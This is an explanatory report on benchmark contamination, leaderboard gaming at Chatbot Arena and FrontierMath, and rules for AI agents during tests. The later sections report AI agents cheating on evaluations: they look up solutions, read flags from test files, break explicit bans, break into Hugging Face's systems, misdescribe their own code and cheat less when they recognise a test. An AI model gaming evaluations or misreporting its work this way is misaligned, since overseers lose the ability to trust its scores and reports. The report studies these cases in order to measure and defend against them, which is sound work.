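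ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing scores on its public and semi-private tasks. It expects public scores to be somewhat inflated because developers can train on those tasks. If the gap between the two scores narrows over time, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. But a narrowing gap doesn't prove a leak, because the gap also has to narrow as a model approaches 100% on both sets.

Scores on public and private tasks have been difficult to compare. In *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, ARC Prize reported that the first version's public evaluation tasks seemed easier than its private ones, although it had intended them to be equally hard. It listed contamination, small samples and poorly matched difficulty as possible causes, but could not tell which was responsible.

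For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize matched the public and semi-private sets more carefully. It accepts an outside submission for its verified leaderboard only if the scores on the two sets are within 3 points. That is a demanding standard for sets of 120 tasks. If a system's true success rate is 50% on both sets and each task is an independent draw, chance alone produces a gap with a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, so more than half of such honest submissions would miss the 3-point range.

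A test can also lose value even if its hidden tasks never leak. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) wrote in *ARC Prize 2025* that developers' models were now overfitting the first two versions of the ARC benchmark, "accidentally or intentionally", but could not determine which. Their evidence was that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, which matches ARC's color code. ARC Prize's test software sends each grid as rows of numbers and mentions neither ARC nor colors.

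The model had almost certainly learned from a lot of ARC material. This doesn't show that it had seen a semi-private task, because the public tasks use the same code. Chollet and colleagues argue that models can now do well on hidden tasks because those tasks are too similar to the public ones. Under Angulo and colleagues' scheme, this is distributional contamination. Chollet and colleagues could not estimate how many points it adds.

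The private set gives stronger evidence because its tasks don't pass through any model company's servers. Contestants also have little chance to learn from their scores on it. In 2025 they made 15,154 entries and received scores on the semi-private tasks, while the private tasks determined the final ranking. The best private score that year was 24.03%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in December 2026 and the winner reached 91.25%. The winning systems can run offline, so they didn't need to send the private tasks anywhere, but they may still have benefited from the similarity between public and private tasks.

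### What OpenAI could see of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist hours or days. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024. Its contributors had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided discussing problems by email, and many people assumed that no AI company had access.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms on which OpenAI commissioned the benchmark. OpenAI paid for 300 problems, owns them, and has both the problems and the solutions, except for part of a planned holdout set. Epoch AI can test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or solutions with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's role, which it received shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in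 December 2024. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying, and Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have told them more systematically.

OpenAI promised orally not to train on the FrontierMath problems. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI disclosed the promise in a public reply to critics, but it does not appear in Epoch AI's written statement of the terms. OpenAI said it had not trained on FrontierMath or used it to guide the development of o1 or o3.

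The second half of that denial matters as much as the first. Even without training on the problems, a company that holds the questions, the answers and the scoring program can test every experimental version of a model and keep the changes that help. It has the attacker's advantage from the yes/no example with no cap on *k*, because no outside server counts its submissions. OpenAI denies doing this for two models, but nobody outside the company can check. Other developers did not have the same access, so any benefit would have gone to OpenAI alone.

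Epoch AI's safeguard was a holdout set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Epoch AI was still preparing this set when the dispute began. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, personally believed OpenAI's reported score of about 25% for o3, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set.

Withholding the solutions prevents accidental training on them and makes cheating more expensive, but OpenAI could still pay mathematicians to solve 50 problems. The holdout is also small. If a model's true success rate is 25%, chance moves its score on 50 problems by about 6 points in either direction. Epoch AI could confidently rule out bad luck only if the holdout score were about 13 points lower than the score on 250 other problems, so it would probably miss an advantage of five points.

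### Errors in hidden items

Keeping test problems secret also excludes outsiders who might find mistakes in them. Epoch AI published a few FrontierMath problems as examples, and a reader noticed that a formula in the first one made no sense as written. The problem's author confirmed the error in a reply to the forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, and Epoch AI corrected it. Apparently nobody had reported it before. Outsiders could not check the hundreds of unpublished problems.

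Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records that the second version of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI released it on June 12, 2026, more than a year and a half after announcing the benchmark. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed problems, out of 350. For most of the benchmark, OpenAI was the only AI developer that could have checked a surprising answer against the official solution.

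Every model scored higher on the corrected version, and the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm that summarized the update. Errors in the old answer key had evidently caused some correct answers to be marked wrong. The old scores were still mostly reliable for choosing between two models, but they understated how much research-level mathematics all the models could do.

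## Rules against picking and tuning models for a leaderboard

Even when the questions are secret and the training data is clean, a developer can test many versions of a model and report only the best score. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, so their scores differ only by random error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best score will be, on average, 2.0 standard errors above the true level. The average is 1.5 for 10 versions and 2.5 for 100, so most of the benefit comes from the first few dozen tries.

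Developers can also tune a model for whatever a leaderboard rewards, which can raise its score even without luck. Both practices were at issue in a 2025 dispute over Chatbot Arena, then the most influential ranking of chatbots.

### From votes to ratings

Chatbot Arena began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types any question, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Arena has no fixed set of questions that could leak, which was a large part of its appeal.

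The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors who have not all played one another. It assumes that a model with rating *R*₁ beats a model with rating *R*₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400)),

and it finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time. For closely matched models, the standard error of a rating after *n* votes is about 347/√*n* points, as Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) show in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. After 3,000 votes that is 6.3 points.

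The best of 27 equally good versions would therefore score about 13 points too high. A 13-point advantage raises the chance of winning a single contest only from 50% to 51.9%, but it can move a model up several places in a crowded ranking.

This kind of luck fades once the model is public, because later votes were not used to choose it. If 2,000 new votes join the original 3,000 and all count equally, the expected excess falls from 13 points to about 8. After 27,000 new votes, it is just over 1 point.

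### The 27 private versions

Singh and colleagues studied about two million Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They disclose that several team members worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and that they began the project after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its rivals.

Public records left out unreleased models, so the team collected 5,864 contests from the site between January and March 2025. A program asked each pair of unnamed models to identify themselves, then asked a trivial question, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. This was unlikely to affect the ratings, because Arena discards votes in contests where a model reveals its identity.

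Judging by the answers, 27 private models came from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. A smaller search of Arena's separate ranking for image tasks found 16 more from Meta. The team found none from academic laboratories.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a model's account of its own origin is imperfect evidence, and they had only one such answer for each of two of Meta's 27 models. The 27 may also not have been competing for a single place, since Meta was about to release more than one Llama 4 model. The 13-point calculation is therefore an illustration of the method, not an estimate of what Meta gained.

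The team submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, without telling Arena, to see what a developer could gain. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

### Who gets the data

Private testing also gives developers data. A developer that hosts its own model receives every question visitors ask it, while one whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data from its model's contests. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while the developers of all 83 models with publicly released weights together received 29.7%.

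Some models also appeared far more often than others. On its busiest day in the sample, a Google test model took part in 52 of 152 contests, or 34%, while no model from the startup Reka exceeded 3.3% on any day. Chance can't explain a tenfold difference, although picking each company's busiest day from such small samples does exaggerate the peaks, for the same reason that picking the best of 27 scores does.

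Old questions are useful because visitors ask some of them again. Of the questions Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January.

Singh and colleagues tested the value of this data by training three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in the share of Arena data in their training mix. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena, using GPT-4o as the judge.

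| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the score on MMLU's multiple-choice questions fell slightly. The improvement would have been worth about 200 rating points if human voters had agreed with GPT-4o, but the experiment didn't test whether they would. ArenaHard's rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's, but that correlation across existing models doesn't guarantee that training aimed at one benchmark will raise scores on the other by the same amount.

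### LMArena's reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed most of the paper's findings and said it was working with the researchers on amendments. The revised paper meets several of LMArena's objections.

| Criticism, as LMArena summarized it | LMArena's reply | Revised paper |
|---|---|---|
| Private testing can add more than 100 points | The simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. The real effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it fades | About 50 points for 20 differing versions, though one summary line still gives 100 points for 10. Agrees that the effect fades if the versions are identical |
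| Identical models can get substantially different scores | The confidence intervals overlap, so this is ordinary noise | Includes the intervals, but still treats the gap as an advantage |
| Open-source models account for only 8.8% | Open models account for 40.9%. The count left out open-weight models such as Llama | 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, or 38.6% together |
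| Arena data can improve performance on Arena by 112% | The test was ArenaHard, which has an AI judge and no human votes | Attributes the 112% to ArenaHard |
| An unstated policy favors large companies | The policy has been public since March 2024. Anyone can submit models if there is capacity, and Cohere had nine tested in 2025 | Maintains the charge |

LMArena also said that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. The evidence on favoritism is inconclusive. Singh and colleagues suspect that only some developers knew they could test many versions, because academic laboratories tested none. But the number of versions each developer tested is also consistent with LMArena's explanation that large companies submit more models because they build more.

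The two sides' estimates of the gain from luck are closer than they sound. Singh and colleagues use an upper-bound formula to calculate an excess of 17.7 points for 50 identical versions and 3,000 votes. The exact average under their assumptions is about 14, and LMArena's figure is 11. The trial with identical copies is also consistent with these estimates. LMArena is right that a gap of 17 points was within the margin of error, but a developer who submits many copies and keeps the best is exploiting errors of that size.

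Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree more deeply about versions that really differ. Suppose the true ratings of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, a figure Singh and colleagues use as an example. After 3,000 votes each, the winner's measured rating would be about 42 points above the average version's. About 4 of those points would be luck, and the other 38 would reflect a real preference among Arena's voters. Singh and colleagues count all 42 points as inflation, while LMArena counts the 38 as improvement and argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

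LMArena's view is reasonable if a better Arena rating means a better model. Even then, the ranking can mislead readers about which developer makes the stronger models. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, the weaker of two model families ranked higher because its developer could choose among many versions while the other developer submitted one.

LMArena also said that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases, which it presented as a protection against reporting the highest score. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, objected that a developer can look at all the private scores and then release the model with the highest one. Readers see the released model's score, but they don't learn how many others the developer tried or how they did.

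### Llama 4

Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 was a simpler case, because the highly ranked model was not the one people could download. In its launch announcement, quoted by Willison, Meta credited an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model with a rating of 1417, which was high enough for second place.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. According to The Decoder (2025), the model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customized this version to appeal to human voters, and that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect". LMArena also promised to test the standard version and publish the results.

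heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that the rules at the time did not specifically forbid customized versions. The model's label on the site included the word "Experimental", but nothing there indicated that the result did not apply to the freely available model. Meta said that it experiments with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimized for chat.

Rumors also spread that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test sets. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, called the rumors "simply not true", according to ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*.

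Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's report on the interview, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, adds that LeCun had almost no involvement with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he was probably not describing events first-hand. But Fortune (2026) reports that Meta later admitted using specialized, unreleased versions to raise its scores on particular benchmarks.

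Al-Dahle's denial is compatible with all of this, because a developer can enter one version in a chat ranking and another in a mathematics test without training either on test items. LeCun's remarks and Meta's admission support the charge that Meta switched models, but not the charge that it trained on the tests.

### The rules since then

LMArena (2025) issued new rules on May 27, 2025 that allowed every developer to test several unreleased versions, subject to capacity, and promised a public list of retired models. If a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, the released model's score would be "provisional" until it had collected 2,000 new votes. A developer that tested exactly 10 identical versions and released the highest scorer could still expect its score to be about 10 points too high after 3,000 votes each, and that score would not be marked provisional.

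The April 30, 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* dropped that threshold. Any model that collected votes anonymously before its release now has a preliminary score until it gets enough fresh votes, but the rules no longer set a number.

The rules also address the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a score on the leaderboard before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must publicly commit to releasing it within two weeks. If the two models differ, Arena removes the entry until it can test the public one. The newest version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these conditions and requires the release to be global.

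Arena has to take the written confirmation partly on trust, because it can't see which weights a company's server is running. It can compare the public model's answers and ratings with the earlier ones, which would probably reveal a large change in style or quality but could miss a small one.

Neither 2026 version caps the number of private models or requires a developer to reveal the scores of models it withdraws. Singh and colleagues had asked for both, suggesting a limit of perhaps three models at a time. Willison wanted any top score to have a footnote listing how many versions the developer had tested and how each had scored.

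Arena could enforce such rules more easily than most maintainers could enforce theirs. It runs every contest and gives every anonymous model its own label, so it already knows what each developer has tested. But if developers refused to have their failures published, Arena would have fewer previews of unreleased models, which are popular with visitors.

A cap would still let developers select models elsewhere. A developer could privately rank a hundred versions on ArenaHard and submit only the winner to Arena. Because Arena would collect new votes, ArenaHard's random errors would not carry over, but the winner would still be the version best suited to Arena-like questions.

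### Tuning for style and format

Every developer adjusts the style of its models, and some adjustments appeal to Arena's voters more than others. Willison notes that bulleted lists and answers of a certain length tend to do well. A developer can train a model to write this way without using any Arena questions.

Something similar happens with ordinary benchmarks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes contamination from "training on the test task", a term from earlier work for using knowledge of a benchmark's tasks in training without including any test items. For example, a developer preparing a model for MMLU might write thousands of new four-option multiple-choice questions.

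Tuning a model for a leaderboard is hard to separate from ordinary improvement. Practice with multiple-choice questions may not teach a model any biology, but it can stop the model from losing marks for answering in the wrong format, and users also want models to follow a required format. A clear list can win votes and also help a reader in a hurry. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, LMArena argued that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing".

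That holds to the extent that Arena's voters want what a model's other users want. Singh and colleagues give reasons to doubt that they do. Arena limits questions to 12,000 characters, which excludes many tasks with long documents, and software developers are overrepresented among its visitors. Singh and colleagues also cite a sample of 33,000 conversations that included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* but none that mentioned Chaucer.

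The team's training experiment is only a rough test of whether the gains carry over. The team concludes from the flat MMLU scores that the benefits of Arena data are highly specific. But MMLU doesn't measure how clear or helpful a model's writing is, so a model could become much better at conversation without scoring higher. A fairer test would use new conversations with different people and judges.

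A rule that simply banned optimizing for a benchmark would be nearly impossible to apply, because the maintainer would have to know why a developer chose its training data. A workable rule would cover narrower facts:

- The model that gets the score is the one the public can use, with the same weights and settings.
- The model does not switch to special behavior when it recognizes the benchmark, which MLPerf, a benchmark of computing speed, already forbids.
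- The developer reports how many versions it tested and the score of each.
- The developer discloses any training data that came from the benchmark's users or that it made to imitate the benchmark's tasks.

The first of these would have excluded the experimental Maverick without requiring a judgment about whether emoticons improve a model's answers. Settings matter because a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user doesn't see, can change a model's style without changing its weights. Arena's April 2026 rules let a developer choose the system prompt for its public model, but the newest version of the rules no longer includes that permission. The disclosure of training data would still depend on the developer telling the truth.

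### How the method of combining scores matters

Many leaderboards combine results from dozens of tasks, so a developer can focus on the tasks where extra training helps most. Gordienko and colleagues treat this as a rigged election, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. Training on a task's test data is like bribing one voter to rank a candidate first. They ask how many tasks a developer must train on to reach first place on the leaderboard.

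How much training on test data improves a model's ranking depends heavily on how the leaderboard combines the scores. Suppose there are ten tasks and 101 models. On every task, the leader scores 70%, the developer's model scores 60%, and 49 other models fall between them. Training on a task's test data raises the developer's model to 100% on that task.

If the leaderboard averages the scores, corrupting three tasks is enough, because each adds 40 points to the model's total and the model trails by 100. Under mean win rate, which averages the share of other models that a model beats on each task, a huge lead on one task counts no more than a narrow one. The model starts with a win rate of 50% and the leader with 100%, and the developer would have to corrupt all ten tasks.

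Gordienko and colleagues found the same pattern in real results. For each model on a leaderboard, they counted the tasks its developer would need to corrupt. On an MMLU leaderboard with 22 models and 57 subjects, the median was 16 subjects under a plain average and 44.5 under mean win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, with 4,507 models and 24 tasks, the median was 13 tasks under a plain average and 22 under mean win rate. Ranking by the median score, or by which model wins more tasks in head-to-head comparisons, was about as vulnerable as the plain average, at 12 tasks.

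They also proved that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to corrupt is NP-hard under mean win rate, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This offers little practical protection, since a developer needs only a set that works, and good approximations exist.

The counts assume that training on one task puts the model first on that task and leaves its other scores unchanged. Training on one MMLU subject might also help with the format of the other 56, in which case training on fewer subjects would be enough. A model's mean win rate also depends on which other models are on the list, so adding or removing models can change the order of two others whose results have not changed.

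Arena's ratings have a similar weakness when models leave. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although only 47 were officially listed as retired. They simulated 2,000 contests among four models while the typical question gradually changed. The final ranking was different when one model dropped out halfway than when all four stayed. Arena says it reweights votes to keep its ratings unbiased however often each model appears, but reweighting can't show how a retired model would have done on questions it never received.

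## Rules on what an AI agent may do during a test

An agent can get an inflated score by finding the answers during the test, even if its developer kept test items out of the training data, submitted a single model and tuned nothing for the benchmark. A chatbot that only receives and returns text cannot look up answers, but an agent has a command line, files and often web search, and someone may have posted the solution online. Angulo and colleagues classify finding answers during the test as acquired contamination.

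Honor-system rules work poorly for an agent's conduct during a test because a developer can't promise what its agent will do over hundreds of steps, even if it can truthfully declare what it trained on. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), an early report from a group that tests AI systems, describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task setup. The models seemed to understand the task, since they disavowed such strategies when asked.

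### The Dreadnode study

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models from seven developers to find out how common this is and whether instructions can stop it. The team works at Dreadnode, an AI security company. It used 23 medium-difficulty tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of capture-the-flag challenges, where contestants break into a deliberately vulnerable system and submit a secret string, the flag, as proof. The tasks came from contests held between 2022 and 2024, and people often publish solutions after such contests.

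Every agent had the same tools, including web search, and up to 30 minutes or 1,000 steps per task. Each model tried each task once under three conditions:

- The first gave no instruction about cheating.
- The standard instruction told the agent to exploit the actual vulnerability, and not to search the internet for the solution or read the flag from the test's own files.
- The strict instruction said that the evaluation was monitored, listed four prohibited actions, and threatened automatic failure even if the flag was correct.

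The team audited all 1,518 traces (records of attempts), then excluded 23 because the model Grok 4.20 had mostly quit without doing anything under the standard instruction.

The usual benchmark score is the pass rate, the share of tasks on which the agent submitted the right flag. Kouremetis and colleagues also report a solve rate, which counts only passes with no sign of cheating. Their third measure, cheat propensity, is the share of attempts in which the agent tried to cheat, whether or not it passed.

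| Instruction | Attempts | Pass rate | Solve rate | Share of passes with cheating | Cheat propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 506 | 41.5% | 26.1% | 37.1% (78 of 210) | 33.0% |
| Standard | 483 | 42.2% | 36.0% | 14.7% (30 of 204) | 18.6% |
| Strict | 506 | 36.6% | 34.4% | 5.9% (11 of 185) | 8.5% |

Without an instruction, 21 of the 22 models tried to cheat at least once. The exception, an older DeepSeek model, passed none of the tasks in that condition. More capable models were neither more nor less likely to cheat.

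Kouremetis and colleagues conclude that cheating inflated some scores as much as fivefold. The fivefold case is GPT-5.4, which passed ten tasks without an instruction against cheating but solved only two of them cleanly. It solved nine cleanly under the standard instruction and seven under the strict one. Claude Opus 4.8 went from eight clean solves to 20 under the standard instruction. Both models could evidently solve many of the tasks on which they had cheated, but the solve rate counts those tasks as failures, so 26.1% understates what the models could do honestly. The 34% to 36% they achieved when told not to cheat is a better estimate. It puts the uninstructed pass rate about 5 to 7 points too high, rather than the 15 points implied by the 26.1% figure.

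Calling some of the agents' behavior in the first condition cheating is also debatable, because they had a search tool and nobody had told them not to look for solutions. NIST's definition covers this behavior, since looking up the answer defeats the evaluator's purpose, but an agent could reasonably have treated using the search tool as part of the task. Agents given the strict instruction had no such excuse but still tried to cheat in 43 attempts. In seven cases, the model mentioned the ban in its reasoning and then broke it.

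### Why earlier audits found less

Two earlier audits of Cybench reported little cheating. NIST found it in about 0.3% of logs, and an April 2026 study called Meerkat found it in 16 of 464 successful attempts (3.4%). Neither figure is comparable to Dreadnode's 33.0%, which includes failed attempts to cheat.

Most of the gap remains when the rates have comparable denominators. Dreadnode found cheating in 37.1% of uninstructed passes, about 11 times Meerkat's 3.4%. The 78 cheated passes make up 15.4% of all uninstructed attempts, about 50 times NIST's share of logs with cheating.

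Different definitions of cheating explain some of the rest. Dreadnode counted a search as cheating if the query showed that the agent was looking for the solution, for example by naming the contest. Meerkat required stronger evidence, such as a downloaded solution. If an agent searched for the solution, found nothing useful and then solved the task itself, Dreadnode would count the pass as cheating but Meerkat would not.

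Kouremetis and colleagues also counted looking for the flag inside the test environment as cheating. That explains very little of the gap, since all but six of the 167 uninstructed attempts with cheating involved a web search.

The test conditions probably mattered more. Dreadnode ran one condition with no instruction about cheating, while other evaluators may by default tell agents not to cheat. Under Dreadnode's strict instruction, 5.9% of passes involved cheating, which is fairly close to Meerkat's figure. Dreadnode's agents also had a ready-made search tool, whereas the agents NIST caught used their coding tools to get online. Kouremetis and colleagues don't estimate how much each difference contributed.

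Cheating rates also vary with the type of task. METR found that models exploited loopholes in 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks but in more than 30% on research engineering tasks. A single cheating rate for "AI agents" therefore means little without a description of the tasks, tools and instructions.

In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and that all five cheated. This supports the claim that cheating is widespread, but a single incident is enough for a model to be counted as having cheated.

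### Leaks that come from the harness

Sometimes the people running the test give the answers away. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, examined the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers nine benchmarks in areas such as coding, web navigation and customer service. The October 2026 audit looked at one configuration for each benchmark, meaning the benchmark together with the agent software that runs it. For each configuration, the team asked whether answers could have leaked in three ways:

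- Models could have seen published tasks and solutions in training.
- The agent could have looked up the answers during the run.
- The harness could have put answers or hidden test information into the prompts, examples or other inputs.

This gave 27 possible leak channels. The team rated 11 open, 13 partial, three unknown and none closed. An open channel is one through which answers could leak, whether or not they ever did. The standard for closed was strict, requiring complete evidence against a leak, and missing records counted as unknown.

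The team confirmed leaks in four configurations, all of them from the harness. Three remain in the current versions of AssistantBench, SciCode and the airline part of TAU-bench. The fourth was an old leak in USACO, a set of programming contest problems. The team did not establish that any agent in the nine configurations had looked up answers. The leaderboard's repair records list 29 visits to copies of GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, but a different agent made them.

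These judgments were difficult. Two members of the team rated the evidence separately and, before discussing their differences, agreed on the incident findings for only four of the nine configurations.

The answers would often have been easy to find. The team ran 40 web searches based on 20 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and 35 of the searches returned a page linked to the task in the first ten results. Seven searches led directly to the solution, and 23 led to part of it.

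Yang and colleagues also tested whether models do better on SWE-bench Verified than on similar bugs outside it, which could be a sign that they remember the benchmark. They paired each benchmark bug with another from the same software project. Two models, working without tools, read each bug report and guessed up to three files that the fix had changed. The team dropped every pair in which either report named the file, leaving 100 of the 199 pairs. In those, GPT-4.1 was right on 71% of the benchmark bugs and 61% of the others.

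The 95% confidence interval for that 10-point gap is −3 to +23 points, so the result is inconclusive. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a gap of 7 points with a similarly wide interval. A study would need roughly 350 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points. Even a clear gap would not prove contamination, because people chose the SWE-bench Verified bugs partly for their well-written reports.

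### Comparing the remedies

Written instructions are the easiest remedy to apply. In the Dreadnode study, the strict instruction cut cheat propensity by about three quarters. Kouremetis and colleagues cite a larger effect from ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that no model can pass honestly. Stricter instructions there reduced cheating from over 85% to as little as 1%.

But the effect depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest uninstructed cheat propensity in the Dreadnode study, at 65.2%, but its rate fell to zero under the strict instruction. Qwen3 Coder Next stayed at 17.4% in all three conditions. In a blog post with the same title, Kouremetis (2026) wrote that the instructions had backfired on four models, increasing their cheat propensity. The full paper treats these increases as noise, because two honest runs of one model could easily differ by four tasks out of 23.

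Agents may also switch to another way of cheating. Between the first condition and the strict one, attempts involving web searches for solutions fell from 161 to 25, but attempts involving searches of the test environment for the flag rose from 15 to 20. The strict instruction explicitly banned both. An instruction also cannot list every shortcut in advance. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) presents a version of Terminal-Bench with planted shortcuts that a program can detect, so researchers can test whether an instruction also deters cheating that its author did not anticipate.

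When developers run the benchmark themselves, an instruction to the agent is also an honor-system rule, because a developer can leave it out of the prompt. A maintainer that runs the test can give every agent the same wording.

Restricting internet access doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. In the Dreadnode study, about 96% of the uninstructed attempts with cheating involved the web, so blocking it would have removed the main way to cheat. But it would also have blocked research that Dreadnode allowed, such as reading about a general type of attack. Some benchmarks, including several on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, are meant to test how well agents use the web. Their maintainers can block particular sites, but copies of the answers may be on other sites.

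Agents can cheat offline too. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with functions that affect the evaluation. Kouremetis and colleagues report that these tests had no internet access and that making the test environment harder to exploit cut cheating by 87.7%. Isolation can also fail against a capable enough agent. OpenAI (2026) reports that in July 2026 its models broke into Hugging Face's systems to obtain the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark.

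Log review can catch cheating that instructions and network limits do not prevent. Dreadnode used an AI judge to read each transcript and a simple program to search for suspicious patterns. The judge re-examined cases where the two disagreed, and a person settled any that remained unclear. The program was necessary because the judge tended to miss signs of cheating in transcripts longer than 100 messages, and the average attempt had about 111.

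*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested ways of detecting cheating on programming problems. An AI judge worked very well when the cheating was unambiguous, and adding hidden tests of the agent's code helped only slightly. Ambiguous cases are harder, partly because an agent's own account of its work can mislead reviewers. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, skimmed the runs marked as cheating, and at first suspected that the graders had made mistakes. On closer reading, peralice found that the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code. Reviewers should therefore check what an agent did before relying on its explanation.

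Log review also requires complete logs, because a developer that runs the test itself could repeat it until a run shows no violations and submit only that run. Audits of developers would have to address this problem.

Reporting clean solves separately lets readers see how much of a score to trust. Four of the seven developers in the Dreadnode study publish cybersecurity evaluations, and none of the four reported checking those results for cheating. Anthropic, for example, described Cybench as "saturated" because of Claude Opus 4.6's near-100% pass rate. It excluded cheated runs from the software engineering scores of the next version, Opus 4.7, but did not apply the same check to cybersecurity.

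The solve rate is also biased, because it counts every task on which the agent cheated as one it could not solve. Leaving out those attempts would raise the uninstructed solve rate from 26.1% to 38.9% (132 of 339), but that is probably too high if agents cheat more often on hard tasks. Where possible, an evaluator should block the shortcut, rerun the affected tasks, and publish the new result beside the original pass rate and solve rate.

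None of these remedies replaces the others, so a maintainer could block whatever the task doesn't require, give every agent the same instruction, review the logs and publish both rates. Someone would still have to inspect the harness to find leaks like those Yang and colleagues confirmed, because the first two steps wouldn't remove them and a log review that looks only for agent misconduct could miss them.

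### Do the newest models cheat less?

In early December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. Their figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward hacking benchmark covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
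|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for the two Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places.

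Each score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a low one can hide a serious weakness. A model would score 4% if it cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24. The benchmark also defines cheating more broadly than Dreadnode did. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a file that another team was still using. The results therefore don't show how often these models would look up a benchmark's answers.

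OpenAI also reported that, in its own simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some of the improvement may occur only when a model recognizes a test. peralice ran Fable 5.2 in a scenario designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. These results are tentative because they come from a couple of days' work and a single scenario. Transformer, a publication about AI, raised a similar concern about GPT-6 Astra, which is unusually good at recognizing evaluations.

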